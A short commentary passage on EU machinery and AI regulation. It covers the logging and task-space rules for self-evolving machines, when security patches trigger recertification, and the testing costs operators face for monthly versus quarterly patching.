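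The article also goes too far in claiming that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent rules specific to AI. From January 2027, machines with "self-evolving behaviour" must stay within their defined task and movement space, and must keep data on their software's safety decisions for a year. It is unclear whether these rules cover a model that stops learning before the maker sells it. If they don't, the forklift in the example could still leave no record of its safety decisions.

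Under the narrow definition of a substantial modification, a planned security patch doesn't normally trigger a new assessment, so much of the complaint about recertification doesn't apply to makers. Operators still have to pay for their own tests. If a warehouse needs a day to test each patch, installing patches monthly takes 12 days of testing a year, while installing them quarterly takes four. But quarterly installation leaves known flaws open for longer, and neither EU law limits how long an operator may wait.
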